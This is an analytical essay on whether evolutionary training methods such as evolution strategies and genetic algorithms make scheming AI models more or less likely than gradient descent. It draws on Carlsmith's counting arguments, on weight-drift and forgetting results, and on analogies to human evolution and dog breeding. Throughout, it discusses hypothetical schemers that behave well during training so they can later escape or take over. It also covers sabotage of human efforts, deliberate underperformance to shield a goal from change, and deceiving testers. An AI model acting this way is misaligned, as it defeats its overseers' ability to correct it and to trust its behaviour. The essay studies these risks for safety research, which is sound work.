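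Of these behaviours, the pirate and the critic are the closest to a change of character, and it is somewhat reassuring that random noise didn't produce them. But a persona is not a goal, and the search was for models that adopted the persona unprompted. ES also takes many steps, and each step moves the neighbourhood it samples, so it can reach behaviours that are too rare to find in a single step if reward leads towards them.

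Other experiments by Gröger and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the model already has. At each layer, they added one vector to the model's internal activity, using the same vector for every input. Across 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, the same as a standard fine-tuning method that can respond differently to each input. The fixed vectors couldn't teach a model a rule, such as sorting inputs by their number of vowels, when its internal activity contained no usable information about that rule.

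If the same holds for goals, a local count would depend mainly on which goals and plans the pretrained model can already represent. That fits the suggestion that a schemer needs only a pointer to a concept it already has. However, no experiment on fixed vectors has tried to install a long-term goal.

### Forty times further from the start

The chance of getting a schemer may differ between a random guess and a full ES run, because ES keeps moving. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared how far ES and GRPO move four models with equal compute. ES changed the weight vector by 1.9% to 4.2% of its length, and GRPO changed it by 0.05% to 0.10%. Depending on the model, ES ended 40.7 to 44.1 times further from the starting weights than GRPO did.

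Hoy and colleagues, whose work Ba and colleagues summarise, divide the movement of ES into progress towards higher reward and drift along directions that barely change the reward. The drift happens because random perturbations don't cancel exactly, as in the two-weight example.

One can estimate the size of this drift. With a learning rate of α, a population of N and rewards rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, each update moves an irrelevant weight by about α/√N in a random direction. After T updates, the typical movement is

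drift per weight = α × √(T/N)

For α = 0.0005, N = 30 and T = 1,000, the drift is about 0.003 per weight. The noise in Gan and Isola's guesses was 0.005 per weight, so drift alone would take a run with these settings no further from the pretrained model than their perturbed models were. Their density measurements therefore cover distances relevant to ES. A longer run, a higher learning rate or a smaller population would take the model further.

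Gradient-based fine-tuning is also noisy, but it moves the weights far less than an evolution strategy (ES) does. ES therefore explores more of the networks that earn equal reward. Whether this matters for scheming depends on how often this random movement changes behaviour, since many weight changes that don't affect reward may also leave the network's function unchanged.

Ba and colleagues provide evidence that most of the weight changes from ES are irrelevant to the trained task. They took models trained with ES, reset the weights that had changed least to their original values, and measured accuracy again. Accuracy stayed broadly stable until they had undone a very large share of the changes. They tested the models on the task that training had rewarded, so the small changes could still have had effects elsewhere.

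The two methods also change different parts of the network. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the 100 largest changes under GRPO were all in the table that turns words into vectors. Under ES, 72 of the 100 largest were in the layers that rescale the network's internal activity. Networks that reach similar scores through different changes might also differ in how easily they could take on a new goal, but these measurements don't show whether they do.

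### Forgetting after the reward stops rising

Drift that damages other abilities would show up as forgetting. Abdi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 200 Countdown problems and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. With ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. The HellaSwag score stayed stable with GRPO. After 500 updates, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO. Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to this larger change.

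Ba and colleagues found little forgetting despite the large movement. They trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on five other tasks. On average, the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose under ES for all three models and fell under GRPO. On single attempts, ES changed the average score by between −0.5 and +1.5 percentage points, while GRPO did slightly better. Ba and colleagues suggest that the earlier forgetting came from overfitting to a small training set.

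This shows that large movement does not always cause broad forgetting, but it doesn't establish why forgetting occurred in the first study. The second study's main experiments used more data, but they also used a different training task and different tests. Overfitting and drift could also both have contributed, since a small training set leaves more directions in which the weights can change without reducing reward.

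After Countdown accuracy levelled off, ES kept changing the model. Its training performance stayed about the same, but its behaviour elsewhere changed. This is the part of the dispute most relevant to scheming, because it shows that some drift affects behaviour that training doesn't reward. However, the drift caused a decline in ability, which random changes can easily do. Drift alone is much less likely to assemble the organised set of behaviours that scheming requires. It could more plausibly produce a schemer by altering the goal of a model that already plans competently.

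Distance in weight space is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. In the test with short answers, Qiu and colleagues measured how far each model's word probabilities had moved from those of the original. The best ES setting earned slightly more reward than the best GRPO setting without hacking, but its outputs changed about half as much (0.81 against 1.59 on their scale). ES can therefore move the weights much further than GRPO while preserving more of the original model's behaviour.

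The range of answers supports the same conclusion. Hayes and colleagues compared how likely models trained by each method were to produce at least one correct answer in k samples. Gradient-based reinforcement learning usually did better with one sample, but evolution strategies typically overtook it at around two samples and stayed ahead as k grew. In several comparisons, even the original model overtook the one trained by reinforcement learning when k was large, because reinforcement learning had narrowed the range of answers the model gave.

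Rare correct answers are useful in mathematics, but a method that keeps more of the original model's range may also keep more of its rare harmful behaviour. If a pretrained model occasionally reasons like a schemer, ES might be less likely than GRPO to remove this reasoning, but also less likely to reinforce it when it happens to earn reward. The mathematics results don't support one possibility over the other.

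### Testing the neighbours for scheming

The experiments above measure skills, outputs and weights. None of them tests a model's goals or looks for deception after evolutionary training.

Gan and Isola come closest to discussing hidden motives when they consider sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability. Tice and colleagues had found that noise can reveal abilities that a model conceals, so Gan and Isola considered whether their random noise had merely disrupted sandbagging. They think this is unlikely, partly because noise also improved a model whose public training data and methods contain no deliberate sandbagging. Still, if noise can disrupt sandbagging, the perturbations in ES might also disrupt the strategic behaviour of schemers. The fragile schemers would lose reward only if the perturbations disrupted their good behaviour.

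Nearly all of this evidence also concerns ES or one-off guesses. It may not carry over to genetic algorithms, whose populations Nisioti and colleagues found to be much more varied.

The method of Gan and Isola could in principle measure the local odds directly. Researchers would perturb a capable model many times, keep the copies that score well, and test each for scheming, for example with Carlsmith's honest offer of control over the reward. If 300 of 500 copies scored well and none of those 300 schemed, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that schemers make up less than about 1% of the high-reward models at that distance. The result would depend on how well the test detects scheming, and it would mean little for a model too weak to scheme. It also would not show what ES finds after many steps, since each step changes the neighbourhood.

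## The case for scheming under evolutionary training

Switching from gradient descent to evolution hardly affects the claims about goals, but it changes several of the claims about search. With a genetic algorithm as the learner, the six premises fare as follows:

| Premise | Effect of the switch | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Far more goals lead to high reward through scheming than in other ways | Unchanged, if scheming still pays | The goals are the same, though a longer episode turns some schemers into saints |
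| Behaving well in training serves a schemer's long-term goal | Weaker | Good behaviour prevents replacement but not mutation |
| Every individual high-reward model is about equally likely | Weaker in large, varied populations; stronger in small ones that run for a very long time | Robustness and order of discovery favour some models over others |
| There is no strong reason to think training avoids schemers | About the same | Evolution lacks gradient descent's preference for smooth functions, but mutations may often damage a schemer's extra reasoning |
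| Training favours simpler models | Slightly stronger | A simpler network has fewer weights that a mutation can ruin |
| Schemers can have simpler goals | Unchanged | This depends mostly on the goals themselves |

Nobody seems to have compared how often the two methods produce schemers, so these verdicts are inferences from how the methods work.

### When schemers earn the same reward

If a schemer and a saint always earn the same reward, selection can't favor either one. If the population is small, mutations are rare and the run is very long, the outcome depends on how much of weight space each type occupies. In a large and varied population, mutational robustness matters too. If the search stops at the first good network, the outcome depends mostly on how often mutation produces each type from the networks already in the population.

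The strict counting argument requires that training be about equally likely to produce each high-reward model. Evolutionary search comes close to this only when the population is small, mutations are rare, and each weight setting counts as a separate model.

The hazy counting argument holds up better. A larger region of weight space is often more robust and easier to reach by mutation, so scheming should usually be more likely when more weight settings lead to it, though nobody knows how much more likely.

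But exact ties may be rare, because a schemer and a saint would have to score the same on every task used for selection, even though the schemer does some reasoning that the saint doesn't.

### At most eight bits per generation

When rewards differ, selection can overcome a large majority, but only at a limited speed. Suppose that one parent has 256 mutated offspring and only the best scorer survives. If a mutation produces some class of network with probability p, the chance that at least one offspring belongs to that class is at most 256 × p. The survivor is therefore at most 256 times as likely to belong to the class as a randomly chosen offspring. Since 256 is 2⁸, the limit is 8 bits per generation.

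The factors multiply, so after G generations no outcome is more than 256^G times as likely as it would be without selection. If mutation without selection would produce models in Carlsmith's made-up ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for each other goal, making a non-schemer likely takes at least 13 generations, because 12 supply at most 96 of the 100 bits needed. If the top 20 of 1,000 networks become parents instead, the limit is a factor of 50 per generation, or about 5.6 bits, and 100 bits take at least 18 generations (not counting the developer's final choice of one network).

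Similar measures exist in biology. *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) measures the information a population gains as the number of bits saved by describing it with its new frequencies instead of its old ones. If one of 256 equally common types replaces all the others, the saving is 8 bits. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022) gives a maximum of about log₂(N/2) bits per generation for a species with N offspring per mating pair. If a pair has 512 offspring and two survive, the maximum is again about 8 bits. Harmful mutations and the wait for useful ones lower the real rate.

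Thirteen generations would be enough only if selection did nothing except separate schemers from other models, but most selection is for competence. If non-schemers leave 1% more offspring, the odds shift toward them by only about 0.014 bits per generation, so a 100-bit shift takes about 7,000 generations. The longest Atari run by Such and colleagues lasted 1,834 generations.

Even if schemer-like goals outnumber others by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, a population of 1,000 networks can't contain schemers and non-schemers in that ratio. It has either no non-schemers or at least one in 1,000. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) describes a formula from the geneticist Motoo Kimura, which counts log₂(1/p) bits of new genetic information when a type with an initial frequency of p takes over a population. For one network in 1,000, that is about 10 bits. The paper criticises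 the formula as a measure of information, because if only two types are possible, finding out which one won can't provide more than one bit. But the formula still describes how far selection has to shift the odds. A huge majority of schemer-like goals may delay the first non-schemer for a very long time, but it doesn't slow the spread of one that has appeared.

Even a small difference in reward can cause that spread. Suppose the top 20 of 1,000 networks become parents, and the standard deviation of scores due to luck in the evaluations is ten times a non-schemer's average lead over a schemer. The non-schemer is still about 27% more likely than the schemer to become a parent. If its lineage doesn't die out early by chance, it can grow from one network to half the population in about 30 generations.

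Selection could just as quickly favour schemers if understanding the reward process helps them score well. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of schemers' extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of their simpler goals. He suggests that developers could deliberately increase this disadvantage, for example by putting models under time pressure or making real chances to escape harder to distinguish from traps.

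### The comparison with creationism

Gyges argues in *Counting Arguments and AI* that people who think AI will almost certainly kill everyone point to the enormous number of possible minds and mistakenly treat AI research as if it drew one at random. Gyges compares this to a creationist argument that evolution is impossible because the chance of a working protein forming at random is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

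The creationist calculation leaves out cumulative selection. Mutations are random, but selection keeps the useful ones, and later mutations build on them. Gyges compares this omission to arguing that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. The calculation also leaves out the structure of the fitness landscape, where working designs tend to resemble other working designs. For example, the proteins that detect red and green light are about 96% similar, so evolving one from the other is much easier than building it from scratch.

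Cumulative selection, which keeps each partial improvement, can find a solution far faster than guessing. Suppose a task requires 100 yes-or-no settings to be right, and a search keeps the best of 256 offspring in each generation, each with one setting flipped. If every correct setting raises the reward, the search needs about 50 generations from a random start. If the reward rises only when all 100 are right, guessing 256 combinations per generation takes about 5 × 10²⁷ generations on average.

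This objection is weaker against the argument for scheming than against the argument Gyges has in mind. Gyges is mainly criticising the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group whose writers have long emphasised the size of the space of possible minds. Carlsmith compares only models that already earn high reward, so he grants that training can find something very rare. Cumulative selection explains how training finds it. But if a schemer and a saint earn the same reward, cumulative selection doesn't favour either.

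The objection about structure still applies. Gyges points out that developers start from the data and systems they already have, so the relevant minds are the ones they can reach from there. A count of all high-reward models includes many that no realistic search would reach. But structure doesn't necessarily favour safe models, because dropping the time limit from a goal may be a small change.

Carlsmith considers the following argument for scheming. By the time a model understands its own training, its goal may still earn slightly less than the maximum reward. The easiest improvement might be to turn the model into a schemer, because schemer-like goals are so common that one is probably close to the model's current goal. He sees two possible obstacles. Gradient descent makes small changes that each raise the reward, and it is unclear whether a goal limited to the present episode can gradually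 extend beyond it, with reward rising at every step. The model's goal may also be bound up with many habits that all concern the present episode, and training would then have to redirect all of them.

Evolution depends less than gradient descent on every small step bringing a benefit. A single mutation might remove the time limit, or the population might gradually lose it through changes that don't affect reward. But redirecting many entangled habits should be harder, because random mutations rarely make many matching changes at once. Evolution therefore seems more likely than gradient descent to produce a schemer if the necessary change is small and self-contained, and less likely if it involves much of the network.

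### Fewer weights to break

Evolutionary search adds a reason to expect training to favour simple models. A mutation breaks a network by changing weights it depends on, so a network that depends on fewer weights should have more offspring that still work. This is an inference from the theory of mutational robustness, and nobody has tested whether it holds for goals.

The benefit to schemers looks small. Carlsmith roughly estimated that a simpler goal saves a schemer at most 50 weights. If a mutation has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking any given weight, relying on 50 fewer weights saves 0.005% of offspring per generation. Over 1,834 generations, this compounds to an advantage of about 10%.

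The extra reasoning could easily outweigh this saving. Carlsmith divides it into working out that good behaviour serves the long-term goal, checking whether the time has come to escape or take over, and, for some schemers, sabotaging human efforts in the meantime. If this reasoning takes 10,000 additional weights, the same mutations ruin about 1% more offspring per generation, which is 200 times the saving. If all the weights are equally fragile, a schemer has the advantage only when its extra reasoning takes fewer than 50 weights. This is possible, because a capable model may already have most of the necessary planning ability for other tasks.

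This calculation assumes that changing a schemer's goal reduces its reward, which may be wrong. Carlsmith credits the AI researcher Katja Grace with the point that a schemer's goal might "float around" during training. A model that behaves well so that it can make paperclips later earns the same reward as one that behaves well so that it can make staples, so a mutation that replaces paperclips with staples doesn't harm the lineage. A saint's goal can change less because it has to stay close to what training rewards.

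Schemers could be more robust to mutation because their goals are interchangeable, even if those goals aren't short. Suppose that mutations change the goal in 1% of offspring, and that this change lowers reward 90% of the time for saints but only 10% of the time for schemers. Saints lose 0.9% of their offspring this way, and schemers lose 0.1%. Schemers have the advantage as long as mutations ruin their extra reasoning in less than 0.8% of offspring. These percentages are invented, but the example shows how the number of schemer-like goals could help schemers even when neither type's reward gives it an advantage in selection.

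Selection preserves only the parts of a scheme that affect reward in training. A mutation that damages the reasoning behind a schemer's good behaviour lowers its reward, but one that leaves it unable to recognise a real opportunity to escape has no effect on reward, because no such opportunity arises in training. The ability to recognise one could therefore decay over many generations, unless the model also uses it for tasks that training rewards. Carlsmith mentions a similar possibility for gradient descent, in which a model stores the conclusion that it should do well in training, and training then removes the goal that led to this conclusion. In both cases, the model would continue to behave well but would no longer be a schemer.

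### Offspring with different goals

Scheming to protect a goal makes sense only if the goal is likely to survive training. The usual argument that it would survive gradient descent is that once a model is trying to earn as much reward as it can, training puts no pressure on its goal to change and only makes it more capable. Carlsmith calls the strongest version of this claim the crystallisation hypothesis, and he doubts it. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years, in return for billions of dollars to give away, while a machine continually adjusts his brain to make him better at stacking. Carlsmith thinks the man would probably come to love well-stacked bricks and might not emerge as the same altruist.

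Under a genetic algorithm, the employer would instead leave the altruist's brain alone, but every year would make a thousand imperfect copies of the best stackers and dismiss everyone else. Stacking well gets the altruist copied more, but each copy may want to do something different with the money. Likewise, good behaviour keeps rivals from replacing a network's lineage, but it doesn't stop mutation from changing its offspring's goals. The only exception is the best network, which some algorithms copy unaltered.

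Suppose that 1% of mutations change a schemer's goal without affecting its reward. A lineage then has a 37% chance of still having the original goal after 100 generations, and about a one in 100 million chance after 1,834 generations. For the goal to have an even chance of lasting that long, no more than about one mutation in 2,600 could change it. Competition from other networks reduces the chances further, since only one of 1,000 equally fit networks will become the ancestor of the entire later population.

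Scheming could still be a network's best option. A network that openly pursues its long-term goal and scores badly has no offspring, so even a small chance of passing on the goal by scheming may be better. The case for scheming also depends on how much change to its goal the network would accept. Carlsmith notes that a model that wants paperclips might still value a successor that wants only blue paperclips. And if the population has a recent common ancestor, many of its members may share a goal, which can then survive even if a particular network has no descendants.

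Evolution probably reduces the number of goals that would motivate scheming. A network gains little from good behaviour if its goal must be preserved exactly and a thousand generations of mutation are still to come. It gains much more if its goal is for AI systems in general to gain power, because its successors don't need to share its exact goal. But as Carlsmith points out, this kind of explanation requires more specific goals, which weakens the counting argument because that argument depends on many different goals leading to scheming. Mutation is less of a problem near the end of training, when the goal only has to survive a few more generations.

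A schemer might also try to protect its goal from mutation. Carlsmith describes a model that checks its own goal and deliberately performs badly if the goal has changed, so that training doesn't change it. In a genetic algorithm, this would remove offspring with the wrong goal, but it would also put the lineage at a disadvantage. Suppose 10% of offspring have a changed goal that wouldn't otherwise reduce reward. The check makes them all fail, so the lineage has only 90% as many successful offspring as a rival lineage without it. Over 100 generations, the rival's size relative to the first lineage would grow by a factor of about 38,000. Selection in a large, varied population should therefore favor lineages without this kind of protection.

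Evolution strategies (ES) have no offspring to inherit a goal. But if perturbed copies of the central network behave equally well despite having different long-term goals, reward doesn't keep the central network's goal fixed, and that goal may drift.

### A lifetime as the episode

Whether a goal reaches beyond the episode depends on how long the episode is, and evolution can make it longer. In a genetic algorithm, the episode in Carlsmith's sense covers everything that affects whether a network reproduces. If the algorithm scores each network on a year of work, it favours a network that gives up some coins in January to get more in June. In Carlsmith's example, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, a strategy game, and the developer keeps the agent that does best in the last game. Selection then puts some pressure on agents to sacrifice earlier games if that helps with the last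 one.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested a similar situation with a game in which a learner plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by a full point, so a learner that always cooperates averages half a point more per step than one that always defects (0 versus minus half a point). The learners used a gradient method that counted only the current reward, and they almost always learned to defect, as the researchers intended.

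The researchers then added an evolutionary outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though the reward and their short-sighted learning rule had not changed. More frequent replacement also increased cooperation.

One reason is that selection after several steps can favour a learner for the later benefits of its earlier choices. But learners cooperated even when replacement happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is already receiving the benefit and scores well. They also found cooperation without evolution. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time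 in three of five runs without any outer loop.

These learners were far too simple to scheme, and they were trained partly by gradient descent. Still, the result shows that developers can't tell how long the episode is from the reward alone. Carlsmith notes that an outer loop may exert much weaker pressure than the gradient descent inside it. A plain genetic algorithm has no inner gradient descent, so all the pressure comes from selection over the period the algorithm scores.

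A longer episode also changes which models count as schemers. Suppose a model behaves well today because its goal is to have as many gold coins as possible by December. If training scores each day separately, its goal reaches beyond the episode, and it may be a schemer. If training scores the whole year, the same goal is close to what training rewards, and the model may be a saint. Fewer goals then count as schemer-like, but the model isn't necessarily safer. It could still hide its intentions in January to seize control of the coin supply in December. Carlsmith also suspects long episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because models trained on them get used to thinking about the distant future.

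If networks leave lasting changes in an environment that their offspring inherit, the episode can extend across generations, up to the end of the training run. Selection may then favour networks that help their descendants at some cost to their own scores. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent a version of this problem in their game by repeatedly moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner received the benefits of cooperating. This brought cooperation close to its original level in most settings, although cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time with ten learners and replacement after every step. The remedy didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made the system more accurate but also caused larger and faster changes in its users' interests.

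## What human evolution does and does not show

Humans are the best-known minds produced by mutation and selection, and writers on AI risk often cite them as evidence about what training will produce. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the comparison in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection favours genes that help their carriers, or relatives who share those genes, to survive and reproduce. Biologists call this success inclusive genetic fitness. People want good food, friendship and love, and many of them use contraception. If selection reliably produced creatures that wanted whatever it selected for, people would instead mainly want to leave as many copies of their genes as possible.

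Yudkowsky and Soares start their explanation with squirrels, which hoard nuts by instinct, probably without knowing that this will provide food in winter. A squirrel that cared only about passing on its genes could also hoard nuts, planning to survive until the mating season. It might even do better, since a few studies suggest that squirrels lose more than 70% of the nuts they hide. But the plan requires concepts like winter and mating, and squirrels' ancestors had to survive winters long before any had a brain capable of such concepts. An instinct to hide nuts was enough, and mutation could produce it far more easily.

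The same explanation covers taste. For people to want food because it was nutritious, genes would have had to supply a concept of health, knowledge of which foods are healthy, and a link from that knowledge to appetite. It was easier to connect the taste of sugar to an existing reward system. Sweet foods were usually nutritious at the time, so the difference between wanting sweet food and wanting nutritious food hardly mattered until people learned to make junk food. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares describes this as a small difference in the training environment that became a big one after a technological upgrade.

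Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from AI training. They argue that chatbots flatter users because training often rewarded flattery, and that "do what makes the user approve" fits the training data as well as "do what helps the user". They think any method of growing a superintelligence, which would include evolving its weights, would run into complications of some kind.

### Different goals, simple goals and scheming

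The comparison could support three separate claims: that selection can produce a mind whose goals differ from the selection criterion, that volume or simplicity determines which goals result, and that the resulting mind schemes.

The human example is enough to show that goals can differ from the selection criterion. A character in *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a fictional dialogue about AI risk, makes the stronger claim that the concept of fitness appears nowhere in human motivations. In Carlsmith's terms, a person with a sweet tooth resembles the misgeneralised model that loves all gold things. Both pursue something that correlated with success in training, and neither does so in order to be selected.

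Carlsmith remarks that human goals have a very intelligible relation to reproductive fitness. This fits badly with the idea that selection picks the simplest goals, since those could have little to do with reproduction. He also suggests that history can affect what counts as simple. Humans probably find "threat" a simpler concept than "hydrogen" because threats mattered much more to our ancestors.

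Carlsmith doesn't treat this as decisive, because evolution is plausibly quite path-dependent, meaning that its result depends on the steps it took. A learning process that reached the same result by any route might still select the simplest goal. But a genetic algorithm's result is also likely to depend on its path, so the human case counts somewhat against the hydrogen prediction for networks evolved this way.

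The sugar story is closer to the conditional-complexity bound, which favours changes that are simple given what is already there. Suppose that linking sweetness to reward takes one mutation, which occurs in one birth in a million, and that wanting nutrition as such takes three such mutations at once. With 10,000 births per generation, the link appears after about 100 generations and the desire for nutrition after about 100 trillion. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown. Nobody knows what share of genomes would produce a primate that likes sweet things, or one that plans its diet for the sake of its genes. It is also easy to assume in hindsight that whatever evolved was the easier option.

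Yudkowsky and Soares make a counting claim, but they don't derive it from evolution. They argue that many different goals could lead an AI to act friendly, and that most of them would have terrible results if the AI pursued them hard. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that the same could be said of a colleague who brings in home-made cookies. Many goals could explain the cookies, including a plan to poison everyone, but the poisoning theory is implausible without specific evidence. The reply leaves out one reason the colleague seems safe, which is that people have long experience of colleagues and very few of them turn out to be poisoners. There is no comparable record for AI systems capable of scheming.

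Scheming requires more than a goal that differs from the selection criterion. To scheme against natural selection, early humans would have had to know about it and raise children only so that some other goal could survive until selection no longer mattered. No early human knew about natural selection. People do deceive each other for ulterior motives, so evolution can produce the abilities a schemer needs, but people use them against each other rather than against selection.

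Many people now know about natural selection, but hardly any of them have children to protect their goals from it. They have little reason to, since selection doesn't change a living person's goals. Having more children is also an unreliable way to promote a cause, because children often grow up to want different things from their parents. A network's offspring in a genetic algorithm may also have different goals, but the network has fewer other ways to promote its own, since it usually can't write books or found institutions.

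### Genomes that build brains

Natural selection changes which genes are common, and genes guide the growth of a brain that then learns from experience. Gradient descent instead adjusts every weight in a network directly, a difference Barnett and colleagues consider critical. The genome contains none of what an organism learns during its life. The human genome has about six billion bits (three billion bases) for a brain with something like 100 trillion connections, or far less than a thousandth of a bit per connection. Selection can therefore shape motives only coarsely. Barnett and colleagues compare selection to training an algorithm that in turn trains a network. It would not be surprising if the outer objective predicted the network's quirks poorly.

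They regard human learning as a closer parallel to gradient descent than evolution is. Someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too, so in this case training produces the intended value. The example shows that learning can instil a value predictably, but not that it always will. It would also be hard to distinguish this person from someone who privately disagreed and kept quiet to stay in favour.

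Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also thinks that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, including the brain's architecture and its reward function. He contrasts this with a school of thought, represented by Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, in which learning within a lifetime is less important. Byrnes thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to that school, and that this explains some of the disagreement about the analogy.

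Soares had used the analogy before the book came out, in *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He expects minds that grow through training to care about odd, particular things that happened to accompany reward during training, much as people like ice cream when it is frozen but not when it has melted. One commenter replied that evolution shapes only the settings for minds, not the minds themselves. The commenter argued that people like ice cream because their brains reward them for eating it, so the outcome is far less strange than it looks. Another called this a nitpick, since humans still show that selecting for something need not produce a creature that wants it.

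Both commenters have a point. Evolution supplied rewards that only roughly track reproduction, and people then learned to want the things that bring those rewards. Most of the gap between reproducing and wanting ice cream seems to come from the rewards rather than the learning. Someone who likes ice cream is close to a training saint when judged by what the brain rewards, but has a misgeneralised goal when judged by reproduction. For developers who choose the reward themselves, the example is therefore mainly a warning against choosing a poor one.

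The same discussion includes a thought experiment in which a designer called Ev, rather than evolution, builds human brains 100,000 years ago. She gives them rewards and aversions suited to life on the savannah, then leaves them alone. Her humans later worry about the position of Jupiter, take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Surprising goals can thus arise whether evolution or a designer sets up the rewards.

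Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* criticises another argument that depends on the two levels. The argument is that evolution slowly built brains that gain abilities much faster than evolution does, so training will also create something inside a network that improves faster than gradient descent can improve it. Ordinary training changes the weights directly, so it is not obvious that it would repeat this pattern.

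Other writers think the parallel between the two searches is close. Elmore, who has a PhD in evolutionary biology, describes natural selection in *AI is found, not designed* as basically the same process as gradient descent, since both are local searches. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, relies on the equivalence of evolution and gradient descent but also mentions differences, such as that a large language model's parameters exceed human DNA in size, and that a model at the start of a session is far more capable than a newborn baby. The equivalence proofs don't remove the mismatch of levels, because even if natural selection followed a gradient exactly, it would be a gradient for genes, not for the connections in a brain.

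The mismatch disappears when a genetic algorithm evolves a network's weights directly, because the genome and the weights are then the same thing. Humans are still not a good model for such a network. Animals whose behaviour is mostly innate, such as hoarding squirrels and beavers, would be closer. Beavers plug holes in response to the sound of running water, but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have made silent. In these animals, selection produced something like a patchwork of habits, which is one way for a network to earn high reward without scheming. But neither animal can plan around its own selection, so they don't show what would happen with networks that can.

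### Evolving the starting weights

Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated both evolution and learning within a lifetime in small networks. Each network in a population trains on a task by gradient descent, and selection then depends on how well it does. Offspring inherit mutated copies of the parent's weights from before this training so, like human children, they don't inherit what their parent learned. Selection therefore favours starting weights from which a network learns well.

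On one task, the networks had to learn facts such as that a canary can sing. After 4,000 generations, the evolved starting weights were no better at the task than the original ones, but gradient descent needed only 148 passes through the data to train them, compared with 1,597 without evolution. Networks normally learn to distinguish plants from animals before birds from fish, and they did so under both SGD and a plain genetic algorithm. Networks whose starting weights had evolved for learning instead came to make distinctions at every level, from broad to fine, at the same time.

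In this experiment, the order of learning depended less on the choice between mutation and gradients than on whether selection acted on starting weights or finished ones. That supports the objection to using humans as a model for directly trained networks. But a reviewer of the 2026 eLife version objected that the results may depend heavily on the settings. With enough extra training steps per generation the algorithm becomes SGD, and with few enough it becomes a genetic algorithm, and both learn the task. The networks had 100 passes per generation, not far short of the 148 they eventually needed.

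In a second task, SGD and the plain genetic algorithm both produced networks that balanced a pole on a moving cart perfectly. Despite their equal scores, the networks acted differently when Midler and Pan Vazquez gave them 10,000 random situations. Their distributions of actions were 0.13 apart on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Two runs of the same method might have differed as well.

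### Short instructions and shallow networks

A change that is simple for a genome can be complicated for a network. In the discussion of Soares's post, one commenter pointed out that a mutation can survive selection even if it leads to ten million operations in sequence, as long as they don't use much of the body's energy. A small mutation might alter how a protein folds, which alters how a brain grows, which alters what its owner finds rewarding. The genome only has to contain the instruction, even though working out those effects would take an enormous amount of computation.

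Most current networks are more restricted, because information passes through a fixed number of layers. A network with 100 layers can do roughly 100 stages of computation for each word it produces. According to the commenter, training therefore favours shallow computations, and expectations based on evolution can be misleading.

A scheming model could follow a short rule, such as "behave well until it is safe to stop", but applying that rule may take many steps of reasoning. A genome might need few extra instructions to build a brain that can think for as long as necessary. A neural network has to fit the reasoning into its layers or write out the intermediate steps. Language models that reason in text before they answer can take more steps than their layers alone would allow, but people may also be able to read that reasoning.

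The limit comes from the architecture, so it applies equally to networks with evolved weights. In this respect they are more like networks trained by gradient descent than like animals.

### Dogs as a better comparison

Some critics of the analogy would compare AI training to selective breeding instead of natural selection. Breeders, like AI developers, decide which behaviour to reward and in what conditions. Over roughly ten thousand years, people bred wolves into animals with strong hormonal responses to human faces and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Most breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. Judged by what breeders selected for, dogs are a fairly reassuring case. A proponent of the comparison concedes that superintelligent dogs might be dangerous, for example if they replaced humans with owners they liked better.

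Dog breeding is the closest of these comparisons to a genetic algorithm, because the developer sets the test and the algorithm breeds from the winners. But dogs don't know that anyone is breeding them, so they can't scheme against it. A more relevant case would be a breeder selecting for docility among creatures that are as clever as people and know what the breeder wants. The breeder might end up with some creatures that are docile and others that only pretend to be.

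Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has suggested that breeding under the careful supervision of the smartest friendly humans would plausibly break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities. Soares gives a reason to doubt this. Townspeople could test Bob as a mock dictator before giving him the whole country, but his good behaviour while they can still beat him up or refuse him the job is weak evidence of what he will do once he commands an army. A breeder's tests have the same weakness if the creatures can tell they are being tested.

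Breeders also work with genomes that contain no concept of what the breeders want. A pretrained language model already has concepts of many things its trainers might want before fine-tuning begins, whether by gradient descent or evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the gap between human goals and reproduction partly to our ancestors having acquired their drives before they could understand what selection favoured. That reason applies less to a pretrained model, although a model can understand what its trainers want without wanting it too.

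### Drives that stayed the same

Some also argue that human evolution gives some reason for optimism. Their argument starts from the observation that natural selection has no constant target. When soot blackened English cities, dark peppered moths survived better than light ones, but the advantage reversed when the pollution fell. Some bacteria benefit from making a toxin and its antidote, but only while their rivals lack the antidote. Once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, and selection favours bacteria that stop making it.

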